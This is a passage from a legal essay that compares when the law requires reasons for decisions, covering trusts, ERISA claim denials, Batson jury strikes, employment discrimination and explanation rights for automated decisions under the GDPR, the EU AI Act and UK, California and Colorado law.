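The judge held that the complaint had not shown that most of the directors had a conflict of interest. But the board's alleged conduct could amount to gross negligence, so its approval did not protect the defendants at that stage. The shareholders' vote did not protect them either, because the alleged facts contradicted the assurance the shareholders had received. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* (2026) points out that the judge still dismissed the five outside directors from the case, since the company's charter shielded them from liability for carelessness. The only claims that went ahead were those against the former chief executive and the executive chairman, who had obtained a $1.4 million consulting agreement.

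The shareholder discovered the problem by suing for company records. The committee handling the sale had kept minutes of only two of its 20 meetings, so the judge ordered the company to produce informal papers about the others. The 2025 legislation limits most requests to formal records such as minutes and board papers, though courts can order substitutes if a company kept no minutes. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) notes that the court did not address those changes when it upheld the new protections.

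### Denied claims under employee benefit plans

English courts applied the trust rule to workplace pensions too. In *Wilson v Law Debenture Trust* (1995), employees whose jobs had moved to another company wanted to know how the trustees had calculated the amount to transfer to their new pension scheme. The judge held that the trustees did not have to tell them, and thought this would help prevent disputes. The Pensions Ombudsman, who deals with complaints about such schemes, has since taken the view that good administration normally calls for reasons.

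In the United States, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) reversed the rule for most pension, health and disability plans that private employers provide. ERISA borrows heavily from trust law and requires those who run the plans to act solely in the interest of the people covered. But under 29 U.S.C. 1133, a plan that denies a claim must give the claimant "the specific reasons for such denial" in understandable language and offer a full and fair review.

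Under a federal regulation, the notice must identify the plan terms behind the denial, list any further information the claimant needs to supply and why, and explain how to appeal. If a health plan decides that treatment isn't medically necessary, it must explain the clinical judgment or offer to do so free of charge. A disability plan must explain any disagreement with the claimant's own doctors. Claimants can also see the documents relevant to their claim, far more than Lady Helen could obtain.

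One explanation for the difference is that people covered by a plan have a claim to benefits under its written terms. Londonderry's trustees were choosing among relatives, none of whom was entitled to a particular sum. A health plan's administrator usually has to decide whether a patient meets a standard, and if the administrator misreads the standard or the medical record, the patient can point that out. But plans often give administrators discretion to interpret the plan's terms. In *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989), the US Supreme Court drew on trust law to hold that courts should generally defer to administrators who have this discretion. Those administrators must still give reasons, so Congress did not accept Salmon's view that discretion makes reasons immaterial.

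*D.K. v. United Behavioral Health* (2023) concerned a girl, known in the case as A.K., who had harmed herself and thought about suicide for years and had been in hospital repeatedly. Her doctors recommended a long stay at a residential treatment centre, but United, which decided claims for her family's health plan, refused to cover it. Her parents appealed several times, sent medical evidence and asked for a clearer explanation. United answered with conclusions that did not address what her doctors had said.

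The plan gave United discretion, so the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked only whether its decision was arbitrary. It held that United could disagree with A.K.'s doctors but could not ignore them. United argued that its internal notes contained more of its reasoning, but the court refused to rely on them because the reasons had to be in the letters to the parents, who could then answer them. In *Baker*, by contrast, the Supreme Court of Canada accepted an immigration officer's notes as the explanation.

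Courts often send an inadequately explained denial back to the plan for a new decision. In A.K.'s case, the trial judge instead ordered the plan to pay, and the Tenth Circuit agreed because United had already had several chances to respond properly. Three months later, in *David P. v. United Healthcare*, the same court found similar faults in another family's denial letters but sent the claim back because the record did not clearly show that the patient qualified for benefits.

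If the reasons are inadequate, the claimant may also be able to sue without completing the plan's appeals, and some courts stop deferring to an administrator that has broken the regulation. But courts generally don't award damages for the defective letter itself. An insurer that sends one usually risks having to reconsider the claim or pay benefits it may have owed all along, and sometimes it must also pay the claimant's legal fees.

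## When does suspicion of discrimination oblige someone to explain?

In most American courts, lawyers choosing a jury may reject some people without giving a reason, and employers can usually do the same with job applicants. If there is some evidence that the lawyer or employer acted on race, sex or another forbidden ground, they must give a reason, and a court decides whether to believe it. Lenders must give reasons to every applicant they refuse, even if no one suspects discrimination.

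### Striking jurors

Before a trial, the judge and the lawyers question a panel of potential jurors. Either side can ask the judge to remove someone for cause, usually because that person can't be impartial. Each side also has a fixed number of peremptory strikes, which let lawyers remove a juror without explanation, even on a hunch they couldn't prove.

The Constitution forbids prosecutors from striking jurors because of their race, but for a long time this ban was nearly impossible to enforce. In *Swain v. Alabama* (1965), the US Supreme Court presumed that prosecutors used their strikes properly. A defendant could rebut that presumption only with evidence from many earlier trials, and some courts kept no record of jurors' race.

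The Supreme Court changed the rule in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986). James Batson, a black man, was tried for burglary and receiving stolen goods. The prosecutor struck all four black people on the jury panel, and the judge refused to ask why, saying the parties could "strike anybody they want to". An all-white jury convicted Batson. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that a defendant can rely solely on what happened at his own trial to raise a suspicion of discrimination.

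The procedure has three steps. First, the defendant points to facts that suggest discrimination, such as a pattern of strikes against black jurors. The prosecutor must then give a neutral explanation. The explanation need not justify removing the juror for cause, but the prosecutor can't just deny bias, or say that black jurors would favour a black defendant. If the prosecutor offers no explanation, the conviction can't stand. Finally, the judge decides whether the defendant has proved discrimination. The Court later extended these rules to defence lawyers, civil cases and strikes based on sex.

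The first step requires only modest evidence. California's courts used to make defendants show that bias was more likely than not before a prosecutor had to explain. The Supreme Court rejected that standard in *Johnson v. California* (2005), because a judge shouldn't speculate about a lawyer's motives when the judge can easily ask.

Two justices in *Batson* doubted that the compromise would work, for opposite reasons. Chief Justice Burger, dissenting, argued that "there is no middle ground" between a strike that needs explaining and one that doesn't. He imagined an Asian defendant, on trial for killing a white person, who distrusts white jurors even though they say they are not prejudiced. If he had to explain striking them, he probably couldn't give a neutral reason. Justice Marshall agreed with the majority's decision but thought it too weak, because any prosecutor could invent a neutral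 reason. A prosecutor might also sincerely find a black juror "sullen" but not a white juror who behaved the same way. Marshall wanted to abolish peremptory strikes.

### A reason that need not make sense

Marshall's worry grew more serious after *Purkett v. Elem* (1995). At a robbery trial in Missouri, the prosecutor had struck two black men from the jury panel. He said one had long, unkempt hair and both had moustaches and goatees, which looked "suspicious" to him. The trial judge allowed the strikes without explaining why. A federal appeals court later held that the prosecutor needed at least a plausible reason to think the first man's hair and beard would affect his work as a juror.

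The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. It held that the explanation at the second step need not be persuasive, or even plausible, as long as it isn't discriminatory on its face. People of any race can have beards, so the prosecutor's explanation was sufficient. The Court reasoned that the defendant has the burden of proof throughout. If prosecutors automatically lost the dispute by giving a poor explanation, they would in effect have to prove that they had not discriminated. A judge can still disbelieve a "silly or superstitious" reason at the third step.

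Justice Stevens objected in dissent that *Batson* had required a reason related to the case. Under the new rule, he pointed out, a prosecutor could say that a juror's surname began with S, but not that he had a hunch. Neither answer bears on whether the person would be a good juror, but others can check the first by seeing whether the prosecutor kept white jurors whose surnames began with S. Similarly, the Missouri prosecutor claimed that the two men were the only people on the panel with facial hair, which the defence could have disputed if it was false.

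### Six trials in Mississippi

*Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) shows how a court can expose a plausible reason as a pretext. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers, a black man, six times for the murder of four people at a furniture store in Winona, a town of about 5,000. Doug Evans was the lead prosecutor at every trial. The state's supreme court overturned the first three convictions, the third because Evans had struck jurors by race, and the next two juries could not reach a verdict. At the sixth trial, Evans struck five of the six black potential jurors. The judge accepted his reasons for the strikes, and the jury convicted Flowers and sentenced him to death.

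The US Supreme Court reversed that conviction by seven votes to two, concentrating on the juror Carolyn Wright. Evans said he had struck her partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same Walmart as Flowers's father. But many people in Winona knew each other. Wright had some connection to 34 people involved in the case, while Pamela Chesteen, a white woman whom Evans accepted, knew 31. Chesteen also knew several members of Flowers's family from her job at a bank. Evans also said, falsely, that Wright had worked with Flowers's sister and that another black juror was his aunt.

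Evans asked the five black people he struck a total of 145 questions, and the 11 white people who served on the jury a total of 12. The Court explained that a prosecutor can use such questioning to manufacture reasons for a strike. If he investigates only the black jurors, he will probably find something to object to, and the record will contain too little about the white jurors to compare the two groups. The lawyer's questioning therefore partly determines whether there is evidence to show that his reason was false.

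Over the six trials, Evans struck 41 of the 42 black jurors he could have struck. The Court relied on all of this evidence together, and Justice Alito called the case "likely one of a kind". Few defendants will have evidence from so many trials, so *Flowers* is weak evidence of how well the third step works in an ordinary case.

Sometimes judges omit the third step. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Rules for Man on Mississippi Death Row*, Evans also prosecuted Terry Pitchford and struck four of the five black potential jurors. He said one had returned to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers convicted of violent offences, and the fourth was, like Pitchford, a young, unmarried father. The judge called each reason race neutral, never decided whether it was genuine, and cut off Pitchford's lawyer when she tried to return to the subject. Pitchford had been in prison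 for more than 20 years when the Supreme Court held by five votes to four, in *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), that Mississippi's highest court had unreasonably found that he had given up his right to dispute the reasons.

### How often objections succeed

Defendants rarely win these arguments on appeal. *Whitewashing the Jury Box* (2020), a study led by Elisabeth Semel of the University of California, Berkeley, examined 683 decisions by California's intermediate appeals courts between 2006 and 2018. The courts found a *Batson* error in 18 of them, or 2.6%. In 2013, Washington's Supreme Court noted that the state's appeals courts had considered more than 40 such cases and had never reversed a conviction because a trial judge wrongly rejected a *Batson* objection.

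These figures leave out objections that succeeded at trial, and we can't tell from them how many of the strikes were discriminatory. Appeals courts also defer heavily to trial judges, who could watch the lawyers explain their strikes. Still, we would expect *Batson* claims to fail this often if lawyers could easily invent acceptable reasons, and judges and legislators in several states concluded that lawyers were doing so.

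### Washington, California and Arizona

Under General Rule 37, which Washington's Supreme Court adopted in 2018, a lawyer must explain a peremptory strike of a juror if someone objects to it. The objector needs no evidence of discrimination. The judge must then disallow the strike if "an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor", even if the lawyer did not intend to discriminate.

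The rule also presumes certain reasons invalid because lawyers have often used them to exclude minorities. These reasons include distrusting the police, living in a high-crime neighbourhood and being close to someone with a criminal conviction. Evans's objection to jurors whose brothers had convictions would probably be presumed invalid. A lawyer who wants to strike a juror for inattention or a bad attitude must alert the judge and the other side so they can see the behaviour themselves.

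California passed a similar law in 2020, which has applied to criminal trials since 2022. The judge must disallow a strike if there is a substantial likelihood that an objectively reasonable person would see race, sex, religion or certain other characteristics as a factor. The law lists reasons that are presumed invalid, and a lawyer can rebut that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence. The judge may consider only the reasons the lawyer gave, much as *Chenery* requires of courts reviewing federal agencies.

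Arizona's Supreme Court went further and abolished peremptory strikes in all jury trials from 2022. Marshall had proposed this, and it avoids the middle ground that Burger thought unworkable. But lawyers can no longer remove a juror on a hunch, even a correct one, and Burger's imagined defendant would have to accept any juror the judge considered impartial.

Washington and California still allow peremptory strikes but no longer require initial evidence of discrimination before a lawyer must explain one. This seems sensible for jury selection, where requiring evidence first saves little time because a lawyer can give a reason in a minute and everyone who needs to hear it is already in the room.

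### Employers and the burden of proof

The *Batson* procedure comes from employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973) is the leading case on when an employer must explain a rejection.

The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas laid off Percy Green, a black mechanic in St Louis, in 1964. He protested that its employment practices were racist and joined a "stall-in", in which drivers blocked roads to the plant with their cars. When the company advertised for mechanics the next year, Green applied, and it rejected him because of the protest.

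The Supreme Court held that a rejected applicant makes an initial case by showing that he belongs to a racial minority, that he was qualified for a vacant job, that the employer turned him down, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. These facts rule out the most common innocent explanations for the rejection, so it is reasonable to ask the employer for another one. McDonnell Douglas cited Green's part in the stall-in, which the Court accepted as a legitimate reason. Green could then try to show that this reason was a pretext, for instance with evidence that the company had rehired white employees after similar conduct. He lost when the case went back to the trial court.

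In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Court held that the employer has to produce evidence of a reason but doesn't have to prove that it was the real one. If an applicant establishes the initial facts and the employer gives no explanation, she wins. If the employer offers evidence that it rejected her because a manager thought she interviewed badly, she has to persuade the court that the real reason was her race.

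An employer can even give a false reason and win. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a halfway house said it had dismissed a black supervisor, Melvin Hicks, for breaking rules. The trial judge didn't believe this but thought the real motive might have been personal dislike. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that disbelieving the employer allows a court to find discrimination but doesn't oblige it to. By contrast, a lender that gave a false reason would violate Regulation B even if its real reason was lawful.

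English law is stricter with employers than American law. Under the Equality Act 2010, once an employee proves facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. If the tribunal is still unsure, it must therefore decide for the employee, whereas an American court would decide for the employer.

### *Ames* and the same threshold for everyone

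Some American courts used to require more initial evidence from members of majority groups. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, had worked for Ohio's Department of Youth Services since 2004. In 2019 the department interviewed her for a management job but chose a lesbian woman, then demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her discrimination claim because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that the department was "that unusual employer who discriminates against the majority". Proskauer's *Ames v. Ohio Dep't of Youth Servs* notes that five federal appeals courts applied this rule.

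In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule that majority-group employees need extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim, because Title VII sets the same standard for everyone. The Court did not decide whether the department had discriminated. Where lower courts had applied the rule, employers can no longer defeat such a claim just because the employee lacks that evidence, before a court has considered whether the employer's reasons are genuine.

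Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, questioned the *McDonnell Douglas* procedure itself. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, they encouraged parties to use the ordinary test, under which a case goes to trial if a reasonable jury could find for the employee on all the evidence. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SCOTUS rejects heightened burden for reverse discrimination claims* suggests that the case may become better known for this opinion than for its holding. Abandoning the procedure would probably have little effect on whether employees learn the employer's reason, because employees who sue can normally question managers under oath before trial. They would still need enough evidence to start a lawsuit.

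### Getting the first evidence

If decision-makers have to explain themselves only when there is some evidence of discrimination, they give fewer explanations, and those explanations are for suspicious cases. They also remain free to act on judgments they can't easily put into words. But a person who has been wronged may never find the evidence needed to learn why.

This is a smaller problem in jury selection, because the defence can see whom the prosecutor struck and hear the answers of those who remain. But a single strike doesn't form a pattern, and Marshall pointed out that where a panel included only one or two black people, a prosecutor could often remove them without having to explain. A rejected job applicant usually sees much less. Ames knew who had been promoted because she worked there, but an outsider may not know who got the job or that person's qualifications.

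The European Court of Justice considered this difficulty in *Meister* (2012). Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in Germany, applied twice for a software job she appeared to be qualified for. The company rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation, and she suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin. The court held that EU law did not entitle her to know whether the company had hired someone else. But it said that a national court could treat an employer's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination, alongside facts such as her qualifications and the lack of an interview. This gives employers a motive to explain their decisions without requiring them to. Meister still lost when her case returned to the German courts.

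## When must an automated decision be explained?

Some laws require an explanation because a computer made or influenced a decision, whether or not anyone suspects discrimination. The European Union has had a rule like this since 2018, and in 2025 its Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed that the rule includes a right to an explanation. The United Kingdom relaxed its own version in February 2026, and rules in California and Colorado are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws differ most over decisions that involve both a person and a computer.

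### The EU's data protection rule

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) controls how companies and public bodies use information about people. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody complains.

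The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Legislation that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

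Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22, even if the decision was in their favour. Article 22 itself doesn't mention explanations. The word appears only in recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no rights by itself.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether these provisions created a right to an explanation, as AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, noted before the EU adopted its AI Act. If "the logic involved" meant only a general description of the system, a lender could tell a rejected loan applicant how it scores people without telling her why it turned her down.

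### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but refused, citing trade secrecy, to say which facts it had counted or how it had weighted them. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

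In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the CJEU held that producing a credit score could itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Had the court held otherwise, SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would have owed OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

The court set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's process was automated. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, which met the third condition. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied, which the German court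 had to decide.

The ruling covers a score on which the lender "draws strongly", but the CJEU did not say how strongly. A score that determines nearly every refusal qualifies, but one that a lender weighs equally with income and an interview might not. A scoring company's duty to explain therefore depends on how heavily its customers rely on the score, which the company may not know and can't fully control.

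### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she couldn't afford it. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

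An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied. CK went back to court, and the judge appointed an expert to work out what the agency still had to disclose. The expert wanted the agency to hand over her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check the agency's answer.

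The CJEU held that Article 15 gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it produced. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. If the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had shown her, it had to explain the difference.

Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because most people couldn't understand either well enough to contest the decision. But an organisation can't refuse to explain a system by saying it is too complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years.

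This would tell CK more than an American lender has to disclose, since the lender can just write "length of residence". But the court didn't say which change the agency should describe when several would have altered the result. CK might also have passed with one fewer unpaid bill, or with a different postcode, and the agency could choose the least embarrassing explanation.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian legislation generally denied access to information that would reveal one. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to keep information secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. The same applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might.

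Under this procedure, a regulator with access to the formula can also test whether a short explanation is true, while CK gets a version she can use. The expert had asked for so much because an explanation is of little use if the company can make it up, and CK already had reason to distrust hers. But she depends on the regulator to test the explanation, and the Austrian authorities had taken years to enforce a ruling she had already won.

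### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which imposes stricter rules on AI systems with greater risks, contains a separate right to an explanation. *Article 86*, which the European Commission publishes in its official online copy of the Act, lets a person ask for an explanation if an organisation based a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

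The right covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. Covered uses include hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. The person asks the deployer, the organisation that used the system, not the company that built it. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

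Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right, so after *Dun & Bradstreet* it will probably add little for fully automated decisions. It matters more when a manager rejects a job applicant after seeing that software ranked her near the bottom. Article 22 may not cover this decision because the manager took part in it, but the employer still acted on the basis of the software's output. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, argues that the explanation must be good enough to let people challenge the decision. But Article 86, unlike the GDPR, doesn't itself give anyone a right to contest the decision.

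It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. Online guides such as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* give its starting date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. It didn't postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable.

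The better argument is that the right does not exist yet, because no system on the Annex III list is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The opposing argument is that Annex III already lists the systems and nothing delayed Article 86 itself. Under the July amendments, the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before those rules start only if someone later changes the design significantly. An employer who keeps using an older, unaltered hiring tool might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities and their suppliers, however, must comply by August 2030, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

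In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed amending the GDPR to turn Article 22 from a right not to face automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The amendment would also let an organisation use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal has not become law, so Articles 15 and 22 still apply as the CJEU has interpreted them. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the German consultancy usd expects agreement on the proposal in the first half of 2027.

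### The United Kingdom, California and Colorado

The UK kept the GDPR's rules, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article, and the new provisions have applied since February 2026. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the article's three exceptions, though tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must give the person information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

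The British Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". It requires organisations to consider how far they reached the decision through profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). It doesn't expressly require the information they provide to include reasons. British courts may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet* when they interpret the duty to provide information, but they don't have to follow the judgment.

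California's rules, issued under its consumer privacy law, apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in decisions about finance, housing, education, work or health care. A person can ask why the business used the technology, how the technology produced its output about them, and how the business used that output in the decision. The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that many automated systems may escape the rules because the privacy law covers only certain businesses. He also calls California's and Colorado's thresholds "vastly different".

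Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it will never take effect because the state replaced it on 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies when the output of automated technology "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people.

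If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to send a plain description of the decision and of the technology's role in it. It must also explain how to ask for more detail about the system and the kinds of personal data it used. The person can correct inaccurate data and, where "commercially reasonable", have a human reconsider the decision. An organisation may withhold trade secrets without showing them to anyone, as long as it tells the person that it is withholding something. Under the EU's rule, a regulator or court would decide whether to withhold them.

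Colorado's 2024 law would have required organisations to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, but the new law does not expressly require this. An employer could perhaps comply by telling an applicant that it rejected her after software scored her application and a manager considered the score. She would then know the software's role but not what was wrong with her application. The state's attorney general has to issue rules on these notices by the end of 2026 and could require more. Lenders must still give specific reasons under federal law, and can use the same notice to comply with both laws if it also contains what Colorado requires.

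Some details of the Colorado law remain unsettled less than a month before it takes effect. The attorney general's office published interim draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on them on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least another twelve months. The office has kept the January date but said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations urged the office to strengthen the rules. In May the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI might delay the law, but Zweifel-Keegan still gave the same starting date on 20 November.

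Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an organisation will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before facing legal action, at least until 2030. A rejected applicant who receives no notice can complain to the attorney general but can't sue to get one.

### The clerk who always agrees

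Suppose an employer's software recommends which job applicants to interview and which to reject. A clerk formally makes each decision, but approves every recommendation without opening an application.

That would probably not take the decisions outside Article 22. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement must be meaningful, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. *SCHUFA* supports the same conclusion, because a recommendation that settles every case can itself be the decision. The facts differ, since OQ's lender could not explain the score, whereas this employer runs the software and has the information. But the CJEU also worried that organisations would get around Article 22 by treating the automated step as mere preparation, and this employer would be doing that.

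Suppose that a second clerk reads each application for ten minutes, considers whether the software was right, and agrees every time. The two clerks leave identical records of approval. Perfect agreement may mean that a clerk defers to the software, or that the software is good. An investigator could check how long each clerk spent on an application, or insert some obviously wrong recommendations and see who noticed. The applicant can do neither, so she may be unable to show that she is entitled to learn how the employer decided unless she already knows.

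The laws treat the two clerks differently:

| Law | First clerk: opens nothing | Second clerk: checks and agrees |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Explanation probably due | Unclear after *SCHUFA* |
| UK Act | Information probably due | Probably nothing due |
| California | Explanation due on request | Nothing due |
| Colorado | Notice due | Notice due |
| AI Act, Article 86, once it applies | Explanation due on request | Explanation due on request |

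The second clerk's position under the GDPR is unclear because the court in *SCHUFA* looked at how often a low score led to refusal, not at how carefully bank staff thought about it. By that measure, the second clerk's decisions look as automated as the first's. They look less automated than the first's if courts ask instead whether the human involvement was meaningful.

California's regulations are more precise. A human counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This excludes the first clerk but gives the employer a reason to hire the second, who might catch some mistakes. The applicant would then gain a careful review but lose her right to an explanation, which leaves her worse off if the mistake isn't visible in her application. If the software has confused her with someone of the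 same name, for example, a careful clerk can't tell, but the applicant could if she knew what information the software had relied on.

Colorado's law treats human review as a remedy instead. The employer must send a notice no matter how diligent the clerk was, and an applicant who asks for reconsideration should get a trained reviewer who looks at the original evidence and "does not default to the system output". The test in both Colorado's law and Article 86 is the software's influence on the decision. This test is better because an organisation can't avoid it by having a person sign off.

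But influence comes in degrees, so this test has borderline cases of its own. Colorado exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. A summary that leaves out an applicant's most relevant job could get her rejected just as a low score could, yet the employer might not have to give her an explanation. Businesses, by contrast, object that too many tools would be covered. Crenshaw argues that the draft rules presume material influence too readily and go beyond the statute.

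### Does automation justify a stricter duty?

If a shop assistant had refused CK a phone contract because she looked unreliable, Article 22 would not have required an explanation. Galina Meister, an engineer whom a German company twice rejected without explanation, had no right under EU law to know whether it had hired someone else. Once Article 86 applies, an applicant in her position could ask about the main elements of the decision if the company had used a high-risk AI system to rank applicants, even though the job at stake would be the same.

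The CJEU justifies the extra duties by citing the "particular risks" of automated processing, including errors and discrimination. The preamble to the European Union's July amendments adds unpredictable behaviour, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. Listing these risks doesn't show that software is worse than the person it replaces, because people present them too, except perhaps for attacks by outsiders. The prosecutor in *Flowers*, for example, gave false reasons for striking black jurors.

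Scale is a better argument for requiring an explanation of automated decisions. Someone with a bad SCHUFA score will get the same answer from every lender that relies on it, whereas someone whom one loan officer dislikes can try another bank. A mistake in the scoring method affects everyone it describes wrongly, and explaining the decision to one of them may lead to a correction for all. The argument also covers some human decisions, since a company can repeat the same mistake by giving all its staff a bad written policy. It doesn't apply to a small firm that uses software to choose between a dozen applicants.

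Automation also makes some kinds of explanation easier to provide. A company can rerun its software with a different income or address and report whether the result changes, but it can't rerun a hiring manager's decision. The company also chose the system and could choose a simpler one. It is therefore reasonable for the CJEU to reject complexity as an excuse, even though Mr Justice Sedley accepted that academic judgments could be inexpressible.

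This is a reason to demand a more exact explanation from an organisation that uses software, but it doesn't justify exempting other organisations from giving reasons. American credit law comes closer to that position, because a lender's duty to give reasons applies whether a loan officer or a scoring system assesses the application.

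## Do stakes, discretion and power explain when the law demands reasons?

High stakes, wide discretion and unequal power are poor predictors of when the law requires someone to explain a decision, although all three are good arguments for requiring an explanation. A better guide is whether a legal standard limits the grounds for the decision, and whether someone can test the stated reason against that standard. Even these two criteria fail for juries, which apply legal standards without explaining their verdicts, and for lenders, which mostly set their own standards but must give reasons.

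### Defining the criteria

Each criterion needs a definition that doesn't depend on what the law requires. Otherwise, its supporters could call a decision important whenever the law demands reasons for it. English judges come close to this circular reasoning when they ask whether the law regards an interest highly enough to require reasons. In a case reported by Estates Gazette, a court applied that test to a council committee that had rejected an appeal about a damp house, and found no duty to give reasons. We can learn from the test that the law ranks damp housing below personal liberty, but not how highly an interest must rank to require reasons, or why.

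The stakes are the liberty, work, money or safety that the affected person would lose if the decision went against them. Discretion is the decision-maker's freedom to choose among lawful outcomes. The power gap is wide if the person can do little about the decision by bargaining or going elsewhere. If a criterion works, the law should be more likely to require reasons for decisions that rate higher on it.

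The table gives rough ratings for typical cases, under American law unless otherwise noted. These decisions are not a random sample, so comparing particular rows is more informative than counting the rows that fit a criterion.

| Decision | Stakes | Discretion | Power gap | Reasons required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury convicts a defendant | Very high | Bounded | Very wide | No |
| Federal judge imposes a prison sentence | Very high | Bounded | Very wide | Yes |
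| Board refuses parole under a statute that lists the grounds | Very high | Bounded | Very wide | Yes, briefly |
| Board refuses to shorten a life sentence under a statute with no criteria | Very high | Very wide | Very wide | No |
| City ends welfare payments | High | Bounded | Wide | Yes |
| State university drops a teacher without tenure | High | Very wide | Wide | No |
| Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal | Often high | Very wide | Very wide | No |
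| Patent office refuses a review on discretionary grounds | Often high | Very wide | Wide | Disputed |
| English council grants planning permission, following its officers' advice | Moderate | Wide | Moderate | Usually no |
| English council grants controversial permission against advice and major policy | Moderate | Wide | Moderate | Usually yes |
| Lender refuses someone a credit card | Low | Wide | Moderate | Yes |
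| Lender refuses a large company a loan | High | Wide | Small | Only on written request |
| Family trustees leave out a relative | Often high | Wide | Very wide | No |
| Employee benefit plan denies a claim | Often high | Bounded | Wide | Yes |
| Directors make an ordinary business decision | Moderate | Wide | Moderate | No |
| Employer rejects an applicant, with no evidence of discrimination | High | Wide | Wide | No |
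| Employer rejects an applicant who has initial evidence of discrimination | High | Wide | Wide | Yes, in court |
| Company's software refuses a phone contract (EU) | Low | Wide | Moderate | Yes, on request |

### Stakes
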